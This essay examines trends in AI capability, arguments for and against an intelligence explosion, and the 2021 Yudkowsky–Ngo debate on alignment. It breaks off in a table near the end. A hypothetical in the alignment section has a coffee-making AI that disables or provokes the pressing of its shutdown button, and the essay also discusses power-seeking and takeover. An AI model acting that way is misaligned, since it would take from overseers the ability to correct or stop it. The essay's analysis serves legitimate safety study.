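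Between 2019 and early 2025, the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR noted that progress might have been faster since 2024, but it had data on only six recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, reports that METR later estimated a doubling about every 3.5 months for recent models, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

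Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, managed tasks of about 50 minutes. The seven-month trend implied about two hours by November, less than half of what Opus 4.5 achieved. Over two years, the seven-month trend multiplies task length by 11, while the faster trend multiplies it by 116.

Such estimates depend partly on METR's choices. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examines how different statistical assumptions change the results. Another from the same month found that about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard automatic test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. So a rise in the measured length does not necessarily mean an equal rise in useful work.

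The industry-wide trend may also combine several separate ones. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continues into 2026, the blogger looked at a general capability index one company at a time. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Because each company was ahead after its own acceleration, a chart of the best model at each date might suggest that the whole industry had sped up twice.

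### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

Task length and capability scores are fairly new measures. Pretraining loss is older and more stable, but companies seldom publish it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki released the figures because he wanted developers to use the measure in shared safety standards.

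In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model that began to produce major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%.

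The break does not contradict Kaplan's formula from 2020, because the formula relates loss to computing power, while OpenAI's chart relates loss to the date. If computing power grew at a steady rate and nothing else changed, then under the formula loss would fall by the same percentage every year, with no sudden steepening. So unless the measurements are wrong, OpenAI must have begun to increase its computing power much faster, found a better way to use it, or both.

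*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the chart. The tokenizer changed long before 2026, so the change could have distorted the comparison with the oldest models but would not by itself produce a break in February.

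He also points out that, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. On this account, the slow years were the unusual ones, and the 2026 models were partly catching up. Others think that AI itself sped up the research.

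Under either explanation, it would have been wrong to conclude from the flat years that pretraining was nearly exhausted. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the new figures as evidence against a plateau. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve for Anthropic, which he co-founded, and that loss has also kept falling. He still considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining, although it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

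### What forecasters expected in 2022

Long-range AI forecasts are hard to assess because few of their target dates have passed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, although they think scaling laws and trends in computing power are informative. One exception is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with participants who included superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and AI experts. In 2025 the institute checked their answers on four measures of AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

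| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General progress in language models raised all four scores together, so the forecasters made one large mistake rather than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 1 chance in 32,000 of all four occurring. But both groups overestimated progress elsewhere, expecting hydrogen made with clean electricity to become cheaper than it did.

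A forecast of this kind went wrong on the MATH benchmark. In 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems, and professional forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected about 13% by June 2022. At the end of that month Google announced Minerva, which solved 50.3%. Its developers had further trained a large language model on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, prompted it to write out its working, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Other researchers had already published the last two techniques by March 2022. A forecaster who examined them would have had a reason to expect a much higher score, though probably not 50.3%.

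### What a straight line can exclude

For about eighty years before 1919, the fastest passenger ships crossed the Atlantic a little faster each decade. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a sudden jump equal to 351 years of progress in the speed at which a bomb could cross the ocean.

Someone who predicted in 1918 that the speed of crossing the Atlantic would soon quadruple, without giving a reason, would have deserved little attention. But an aircraft designer could have explained that aeroplanes were already much faster than ships and were flying further every year, so the record would jump once they could cover the roughly 1,600 miles needed. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, which raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic to about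 10,000 knots in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of knots to get that far, so anyone following the range of rockets could have foreseen the jump, though not from the past speeds of ships and bombers.

The survey suggests how strongly a trend counts against a claim with no stated cause. If the chance of a clear jump of a century or more is 1 in 1,000 per year, a prediction of one next year, with no cause given, starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000. If it passed the engineer's quick glance, its probability would be about 0.9%. A $5,000 check would then be worthwhile only if a correct prediction were worth more than about $560,000, so most people could reasonably ignore the claim.

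A trend gives much less reason to dismiss a specific mechanism that would change its slope. Fifteen of the 38 trends in the survey had changed pace sharply at some point, and the recent AI trends did so within a few years. When someone proposes a new source of training data or a new training method, the old slope shows only how fast progress was without it. Whether the mechanism would make a difference depends on data, computing power and methods, and researchers can often test part of this on a small model.

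A mechanism can also work well without changing the trend. Penicillin cures syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deaths were already falling quickly before the drug came into wide use, and the medicine it replaced was about as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. A steady trend often consists of a series of such improvements, so the proponent of a new mechanism has to show that it would produce faster improvement than usual.

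## Past growth as a case against an intelligence explosion

An AI system that does AI research could change the slope of a trend in AI progress. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than anyone at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better version of itself, which could do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Many people reject this forecast because nothing like it has happened in any economy or technology.

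### How the feedback works

In the growth equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, R researchers with a stock of ideas A produce δ × R^λ × A^φ new ideas a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how recent papers adapt it to AI. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how much research they do with a given amount of computing power. If the computing power C is fixed, the research workforce is C × A, so every improvement enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. The equation becomes

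growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If it is less than 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the growth rate falls. In the invented example below, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | φ = 0.5, so λ + φ = 1.3 | φ = −0.1, so λ + φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
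| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

In the accelerating case, the formula reaches infinity after 5.3 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, because some limit would intervene first. The formula could still describe a large part of the rise. He also points out that each round of improvement takes time, since someone has to build and train the new system. If every round takes at least three months, say, A cannot reach infinity in a finite time, although it may still grow faster than any exponential.

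Past growth bears on this mechanism through λ and φ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that φ is about −2.1 for the American economy as a whole, assuming λ is 1. If AI research were equally hard, λ + φ would be about −1.1, so A would rise by less each year and there would be no explosion. But AI research may be easier or harder than research in general, so anyone using this argument has to measure λ and φ for AI.

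### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea of an intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could improve itself well enough might become far more capable than humanity within weeks, perhaps in the hands of one small team.

Hanson did not rule out very fast growth. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Each change made growth roughly 60 to 250 times faster. If another change followed the same pattern, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

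He objected to the idea that a single project would outgrow everyone else. Farming and industry had spread because people copied, traded and adapted new methods, so no small group kept the gains. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help the team build still better ones. The tools were very good, but the team didn't take over the computer industry.

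Hanson relied on a trend with only two changes of pace, so the range of 60 to 250 is weak evidence about a third. His claim about sharing had better support, from economic research on how innovations spread. He also spent weeks discussing Yudkowsky's mechanism, so he did not dismiss it without examining it.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody in Hanson's record of past growth could redesign their own brains. Farmers and engineers improved their tools and institutions but had much the same brains as hunters.

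In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that he had made a mistake in 2008 by concentrating on self-improvement because it was his best argument against Hanson. He had overlooked the more mundane possibility that Hanson was wrong because researchers could make AI far more capable just by using much more computing power, long before it improved itself. Yudkowsky did not withdraw the self-improvement argument, but said he had always meant it to explain how AI would go far beyond human ability, not how it would reach human ability.

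Neither man predicted the next fifteen years well. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and he expected AI to need many such facts, but general learning methods did better. Still, the progress came from several large companies that copied one another's ideas and spent billions of dollars, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team with a secret method.

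### Steady growth

Economists often start from the United States' 150-year record of 2% annual growth. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that period, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate. Someone could reasonably expect that AI won't either.

This argument relies on a trend that is much less steady over longer periods. Ord cites Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that population and economic growth had sped up greatly over the past million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people. Kremer explained this as a loop in which more people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and more food supported more people. In most countries the loop stopped working when people began having fewer children as they became richer. AI might restart the loop, because a company that earns more from AI can buy more chips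 and run more AI researchers.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a related reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems do grows more than 500 times as fast. In an invented case, human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does one, with human work growing by 5% a year and AI work growing tenfold. The total has grown by about 6% over the past year, and it grows by 14%, 83% and 431% in the next three. Until shortly before growth accelerates, total research effort is almost entirely human, so its past growth is weak evidence of what AI will add.

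A larger workforce may still produce disappointing results, as it did in the American data Jones used. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument explains why steady growth in the past is weak evidence that growth will stay steady, but it doesn't show that λ + φ is above 1.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and other economists also give a reason, independent of the trend, to expect slow growth. Producing something usually requires many tasks, and the ones people can't speed up, which Jones calls weak links, limit total output. If an AI writes code instantly but a researcher still needs a day to decide what to test, the project takes at least a day.

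Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks at no cost, and every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If the human researchers all move to the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. So the effect of weak links depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI has built this into a model of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets researchers make up for some of the shortage in one task by doing more of another. With the degree of substitution he assumes, AI that does 90% of the tasks could raise output by up to about 370 times instead of ten. He then derives two conditions for an explosion with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of people:

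- AI must become efficient enough that each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do.
- The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough that each such doubling also more than doubles the limit set by the human tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If AI only learns to do more kinds of task, the company must spread the same chips across more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the human limit, the figure is 3.45, also with a wide interval. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

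These figures describe trends in software and leave out the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. The need for experiments may be the more serious constraint. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to study whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model, extra researchers could do so. But when they took into account that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they found that researchers and computing power were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back progress.

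Weak links are therefore a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but economists who make this argument have examined the mechanism. They use past data to estimate how easily one input can replace another.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first, because they kept buildings designed around a single steam engine. They took about forty years to redesign the factories, retrain workers and see large gains in productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where a mistake could hurt someone.

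They also doubt that more research necessarily means faster progress. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. For example, most of the field neglected neural networks for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a trend in how technologies spread, and they explain its causes. Those causes are mostly absent from the feedback loop in Good's argument. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it works, without waiting for a regulator or rebuilding a factory. An explosion in AI research could therefore begin while hospitals and law firms were still testing older software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against a forecast that the whole economy will change within a year or two.

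One of their points, that people learn what works by trying it, does apply inside the company. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated searchers who test one idea at a time. A more intelligent searcher chooses better ideas but needs just as long for each test. A searcher who always chose the best available idea could be at most ten times as fast as one who chose it a tenth of the time and otherwise guessed. When tests were slow, as in a laboratory, even the perfect searcher needed about 900 units of time, compared with about nine when tests were a hundred times faster.

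Luuk partly built his conclusion into the simulation by fixing the time per test, although a clever researcher can often find a quicker test. He also accepts that his limit is weak in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. That research still needs chips to run its tests, so his argument leads back to the question of computing power.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that in the sixty years since Good's paper there have been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He says that every experiment in self-improvement has produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people, not models, have invented every major new design. He concludes that anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem should become more sceptical.

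Most of the sixty years since Good proposed an intelligence explosion are not evidence against one. His argument requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines, and no computer in 1975 or 2005 came close. There would have been no explosion in those years whether or not Good was right, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they should not change anyone's odds. Only the last few years, in which AI could do some research, are evidence. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 62 chance of an explosion in the next year only if all sixty years are counted as trials in which one could have happened.

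Experiments that level off are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2008 with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. If each neutron in such a pile leads to 0.9 further neutrons on average, one neutron produces a total of ten and the reaction dies out. At 0.99, one neutron produces a hundred and the reaction still dies out. On 2 December, Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the reaction kept growing until he stopped it. Someone who had watched only the earlier stages would have seen the reaction level off every time. Fermi expected the change because he had measured how this average rose with each layer.

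Of course, a pile of bricks without uranium doesn't explode either, and there is no reason to expect it to. El Louadi does offer evidence about the mechanism itself, a smooth fall in model error with no sign of self-acceleration. But he calculated that error from the growth of computing power, using the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, instead of measuring it. His chart therefore could not have shown an acceleration that came from better research.

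He also notes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2021 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The rise in spending is better evidence, since it fits the view that ideas are getting harder to find.

### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

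In a blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, suggests that companies investing in a "superintelligence singularity" are much like car makers in 1925 would have been if they had all invested in a car that needs no fuel. If he is right, critics can reject an intelligence explosion as an engineer rejects a perpetual motion machine, without examining how it is supposed to work.

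For that they would need a constraint, and Lawrence looks for one in the connection between information and heat. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases a bit of information must release at least kT × ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Lawrence has written a paper on an abstract game in which entropy increases under fixed rules, and he hopes it will lead to a similar law for intelligence. He says the work is still far from that goal and that he has probably made mistakes. He nevertheless has "no doubt" that the promise of superintelligence is as silly as that of perpetual motion.

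That confidence doesn't come from any law he has derived. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but today's computers use far more. An AI chip uses roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation, which is more than 100,000 times the minimum even if each operation erases a thousand bits.

The comparison also fits the scope condition poorly. A perpetual motion machine has to run with nothing coming in, whereas a data centre takes in electricity, new chips and data. An AI that improves its own software is more like an engineer who improves a steam engine. The earliest steam engines turned about 1% of the energy in their coal into work, and the best gas power stations now reach more than 60%. The second law of thermodynamics set a maximum efficiency for all of these engines but did not determine how fast engineers could approach it. A similar law for AI might set an upper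 limit on A, but an explosion could still happen below that limit.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

Until 2026 there was little direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

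The main published measure is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change. The result also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data by a single jump.

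METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, where METR found nothing likely to stop further acceleration.

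A doubled rate of progress implies that researchers' labour has sped up by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if training compute grew no faster than before, software must have improved two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Keeping up the pace as ideas get harder to find might require a speedup of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and her figures depend on a very simple model.

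Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's attribution to AI leaves out the computing power used for experiments rather than training. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion to the productivity gain, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. That increase in chips is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, but it matters for the feedback loop because the company would have had to buy or divert them.

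Anthropic is more cautious about current models. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing is therefore mainly a forecast, and the company made it while preparing to sell shares. METR leans towards an earlier date, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

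The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts earlier in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published on the day of Anthropic's filing. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the new forecast is hardly independent support for METR's finding.

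### Which dismissals survive

The evidence from Anthropic weakens El Louadi's argument the most. A year after he wrote that there was no sign of self-acceleration, METR found that AI was probably speeding up AI research at a leading company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI still cannot make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed an explosion, but he can no longer use the whole sixty years as evidence that the proposed mechanism has no effect.

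The evidence also makes it harder to dismiss an acceleration on the grounds that progress has been steady. At least one important trend has steepened, and OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, though the reasons are disputed. The American economy's growth rate is still 2%, but that rate does not measure AI research.

The argument from weak links still stands, and Cotra's calculation supports it. If researchers became ten times as productive and progress only doubled, something other than their productivity was limiting progress. Tadepalli makes a similar point about chips for experiments. But weak links did not prevent the doubling, and METR saw no sign that they would soon prevent a further rise. There is too little published evidence to determine how strongly weak links limit progress.

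METR's results also do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, because METR measured models on well-specified tasks and not changes in hospitals or factories. Hanson's objection to the idea that a single project could leave everyone behind is nearly as strong as before, because a twofold acceleration at one company is far from a takeover in weeks. Lawrence's comparison is no weaker than before, but it never justified dismissing an intelligence explosion, because it was not backed by a law.

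A year in which the rate of progress doubled would not show that an explosion had begun, because this could happen whether λ + φ is below or above 1. If it is below 1, new AI assistance could raise the rate once, but the rate would then slowly fall as ideas became harder to find. If it is above 1, the rate would keep rising even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and people. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure that rate by recording how much computing power each new model needs to do the same research tasks.

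## Whether alignment proposals can be rejected like perpetual motion machines

As AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, people will depend on them even where nobody can check all their work. Researchers have proposed many ways to build AI systems that act as intended, a task they call alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most of these proposals never address the central difficulty, and that someone who understands it can reject them without working through the details.

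Eliezer Yudkowsky compares people who make alignment proposals to inventors of perpetual motion machines. In a series of written conversations in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, he complained that when he argued someone out of one design, they came back with another so complicated that they couldn't follow the refutation. Scott Alexander, who summarised the exchange on his blog Astral Codex Ten, pictures the inventor responding to criticism by adding "a few more pulleys and a waterwheel or two".

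### The difficulty

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that a powerful AI would have to search a huge number of possible actions for ones that lead to the right result, for example to design a new vaccine. He calls this search "consequentialism", a word that moral philosophers use for something else. People do it too. Someone who moves from a village to a city finds food in both places by making quite different movements, so something in them must be choosing movements based on their results.

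Yudkowsky then argues that this ability generalizes widely. Evolution shaped people to survive on the savannah, but they later proved theorems and flew to the Moon. A system that has learned to drive red cars can almost drive blue ones, even if nobody wanted it to, because the tasks have almost everything in common. He thinks science and taking over the world also have much more in common than most people realise.

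An AI that pursues a result usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Yudkowsky poses the exercise of designing an AI that lets people press its shutdown button but does not try to make them press it. In an invented example, an AI scores one point for each cup of coffee it makes and expects to make ten more. If shutdown is worth nothing, the AI gains ten points by disabling the button. If shutdown is worth twenty points, the AI gains by provoking someone into pressing it. If shutdown is worth exactly ten points, the AI has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would not give up making even one cup to repair it.

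People often respond that they will build an AI that does not use explicit scores. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that an engine need not obey thermodynamics because it is not one of the Carnot engines in the textbook. He thinks whatever makes the new system good at getting results will have the same structure as in an AI that uses explicit scores.

Ngo suggested an AI that writes plans for situations people describe to it but does not carry them out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but replied that if someone gave the planner a description of the real world and acted on its output, the planner would be much like the dangerous system it was meant to replace. He added that people could not fully check a plan for, say, a new kind of microscopic machine. Alexander had found the case for such limited tools convincing, but this reply changed his mind.

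Yudkowsky's argument that every added safeguard leaves the danger in place resembles the one against the spreadsheet in "Perpetual Motion Beliefs", where extra gears could hide a mistake but not remove it. A physicist can prove this about gears, but Yudkowsky has no comparable proof about safeguards and argues from examples such as the shutdown button.

Ngo doubted that the abilities go together so closely. He said people seek power partly because evolution rewarded it, and an AI trained to answer questions or prove theorems might become much better than people at those tasks without seeking power. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could reason a little but lost track of longer tasks. Ngo also pointed out that people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. Someone who did not know that the brain has separate areas for sight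 and hearing might assume that every mind that can see can also hear.

Yudkowsky also conceded that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little". He thought an AI might surpass people at proving theorems without becoming dangerous, and that if theorems alone could save the world, researchers should build such an AI at once. So the major results AI has since produced in mathematics do not count against him.

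### Ngo asks for predictions

Nine days after the first conversation, Ngo asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made. The theory was expected utility, here roughly the idea that a mind good at getting results weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely that outcome is. Ngo reasoned that a theory with such strong implications for machines nobody had built should also have predicted something people could already check.

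Yudkowsky replied that the theory was so simple that its predictions sounded like common sense. People want some things more than others, and if a regulation blocks one way of making money, they look for another. He compared this with predicting from evolution that people will enjoy sex. That is a real prediction, since animals might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead, but it impresses nobody because everyone already knew the answer. He said that natural selection and human beings were the only general problem-solvers available for study, so anyone with an opinion about future AI had to reason from those two.

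Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and he thought advance predictions were nearly the only reliable protection against this. He also wanted evidence that Yudkowsky was deriving the theory's consequences correctly. Bayes' theorem supports him here, because people would look for ways around regulations whether or not we could train an AI to accept correction. Their doing so therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence about training.

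Yudkowsky later wrote that Ngo was judging expected utility as if it were a theory like Newton's law of gravity, when it was more like calculus, which no one expects to predict a planet's motion by itself. He thought the proper question was how anyone knows that a particular thing in the world behaves like the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was precise enough to apply at all. Being asked where expected utility went wrong about AI felt to him a little like being asked where fluid dynamics went wrong about the economy, since money may "flow" only as a metaphor.

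Yudkowsky claimed less certainty about AI than he would have about thermodynamics, where he said he would have called the idea a perpetual motion machine and not debated it. On AI, he was willing to say how things looked while watching for a "miracle", meaning a helpful development that nobody had foreseen. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out which way is probably north and starts walking, but with less confidence than if he had a map.

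### Theories that seem impossible to doubt

In the comments on this conversation, a reader, dxu, argued that someone who understands certain theories well enough can no longer imagine a coherent world in which they are false. Before learning Noether's theorem, a student can picture a universe just like ours except that energy is not conserved, but afterwards sees that the laws of physics would have to be different too. Dxu thought that critics of such a theory should therefore attack its derivation or premises, or show why it does not apply, instead of asking for more predictions.

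Ngo objected that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have offered deep theories connecting AI with capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution. Someone who had to refute each of these before doubting it would end up believing all of them. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky could trust his own intuitions, but argued that outsiders who did not share them needed some evidence that those intuitions were accurate.

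Ngo's point holds for insiders too, because failing to imagine an alternative is weak evidence that there is none. For centuries, able mathematicians took Euclid's geometry to be the only possible one. A theory can also be beyond doubt and still not apply to a given case. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, used addition to make this point. Nobody can imagine 2 + 3 differing from 3 + 2, but putting on shoes and then socks gives a different result from putting on socks and then shoes.

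Another researcher, John Wentworth, offered a prediction of the kind Ngo had asked for. Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back, using up energy. Wentworth predicted that biologists could assign a value to every substance in a bacterium's metabolism, including its energy supply, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose a cell turned A into B, B into C and C back into A, using energy at each step. No set of values would fit this loop, because each substance would have to be worth more than the one before it.

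If biologists found a cell that did this, Wentworth expected the apparent waste to serve some purpose, such as letting the cell respond quickly. If it served none, he would count that heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. However, Wentworth had not seen data that tested the prediction, and even if it held, that would be little evidence about whether a trained AI would resist correction.

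### Deep knowledge

Shimi had also expected deep theories to produce forecasts. He changed his mind after rereading Yudkowsky's older essays to understand his idea of deep knowledge. Shimi reads it as a compact causal explanation of which kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right. Its main use is to rule out whole regions of possibility, as thermodynamics rules out every perpetual motion machine without showing how to build a good engine. Yudkowsky's weak inside view has the same limit.

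Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who was confident of general relativity before astronomers had tested its new predictions. Shimi takes this to mean that Einstein had already used general principles to exclude nearly every alternative. A reader objected that Einstein had spent more than a year on a wrong path, and had returned partly because his calculations did not match Mercury's orbit. Shimi accepted the correction but still thought that the principles had excluded most of the alternatives. But Einstein needed an observation to find his mistake, and alignment researchers cannot make comparable observations of machines that do not exist yet.

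Shimi thought outsiders could check a claim to deep knowledge, though with a lot of work. They would have to find out which past successes the knowledge was meant to explain, see whether they could derive those successes from it, and then see whether it ruled out much in a new field. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was in effect saying "Trust me," because he kept telling people that they had not done the homework and that he could not say what the homework was.

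Shimi's account also suggests a way to decide which proposals to read. Scientists would take more interest in an inventor who discussed thermodynamics and offered a plausible way around it. Yudkowsky likewise wants alignment proposals to begin with the key problem and the proposed trick for solving it.

If one proposal in 100 is sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones explain how they deal with the difficulty, then a proposal with an explanation has about 1 chance in 23 of being sound. A proposal without one has about 1 chance in 800, so a busy reader can reasonably put it aside. But there may also be a 30% chance that the difficulty is not real, in which case sound proposals would address it no more often than unsound ones. The chance that a proposal without an explanation is sound then rises to about 1 in 260, and roughly three quarters of that chance comes from the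 possibility that the critic is wrong about the difficulty. The filter still saves time, but it doesn't justify as much confidence as a law of physics would.

### The comparison with the second law

An engineer has several grounds for rejecting a machine that draws work from the heat of the sea. The argument for rejecting AI alignment proposals has only partial counterparts to them.

| Support for the second law | Counterpart for AI |
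|---|---|
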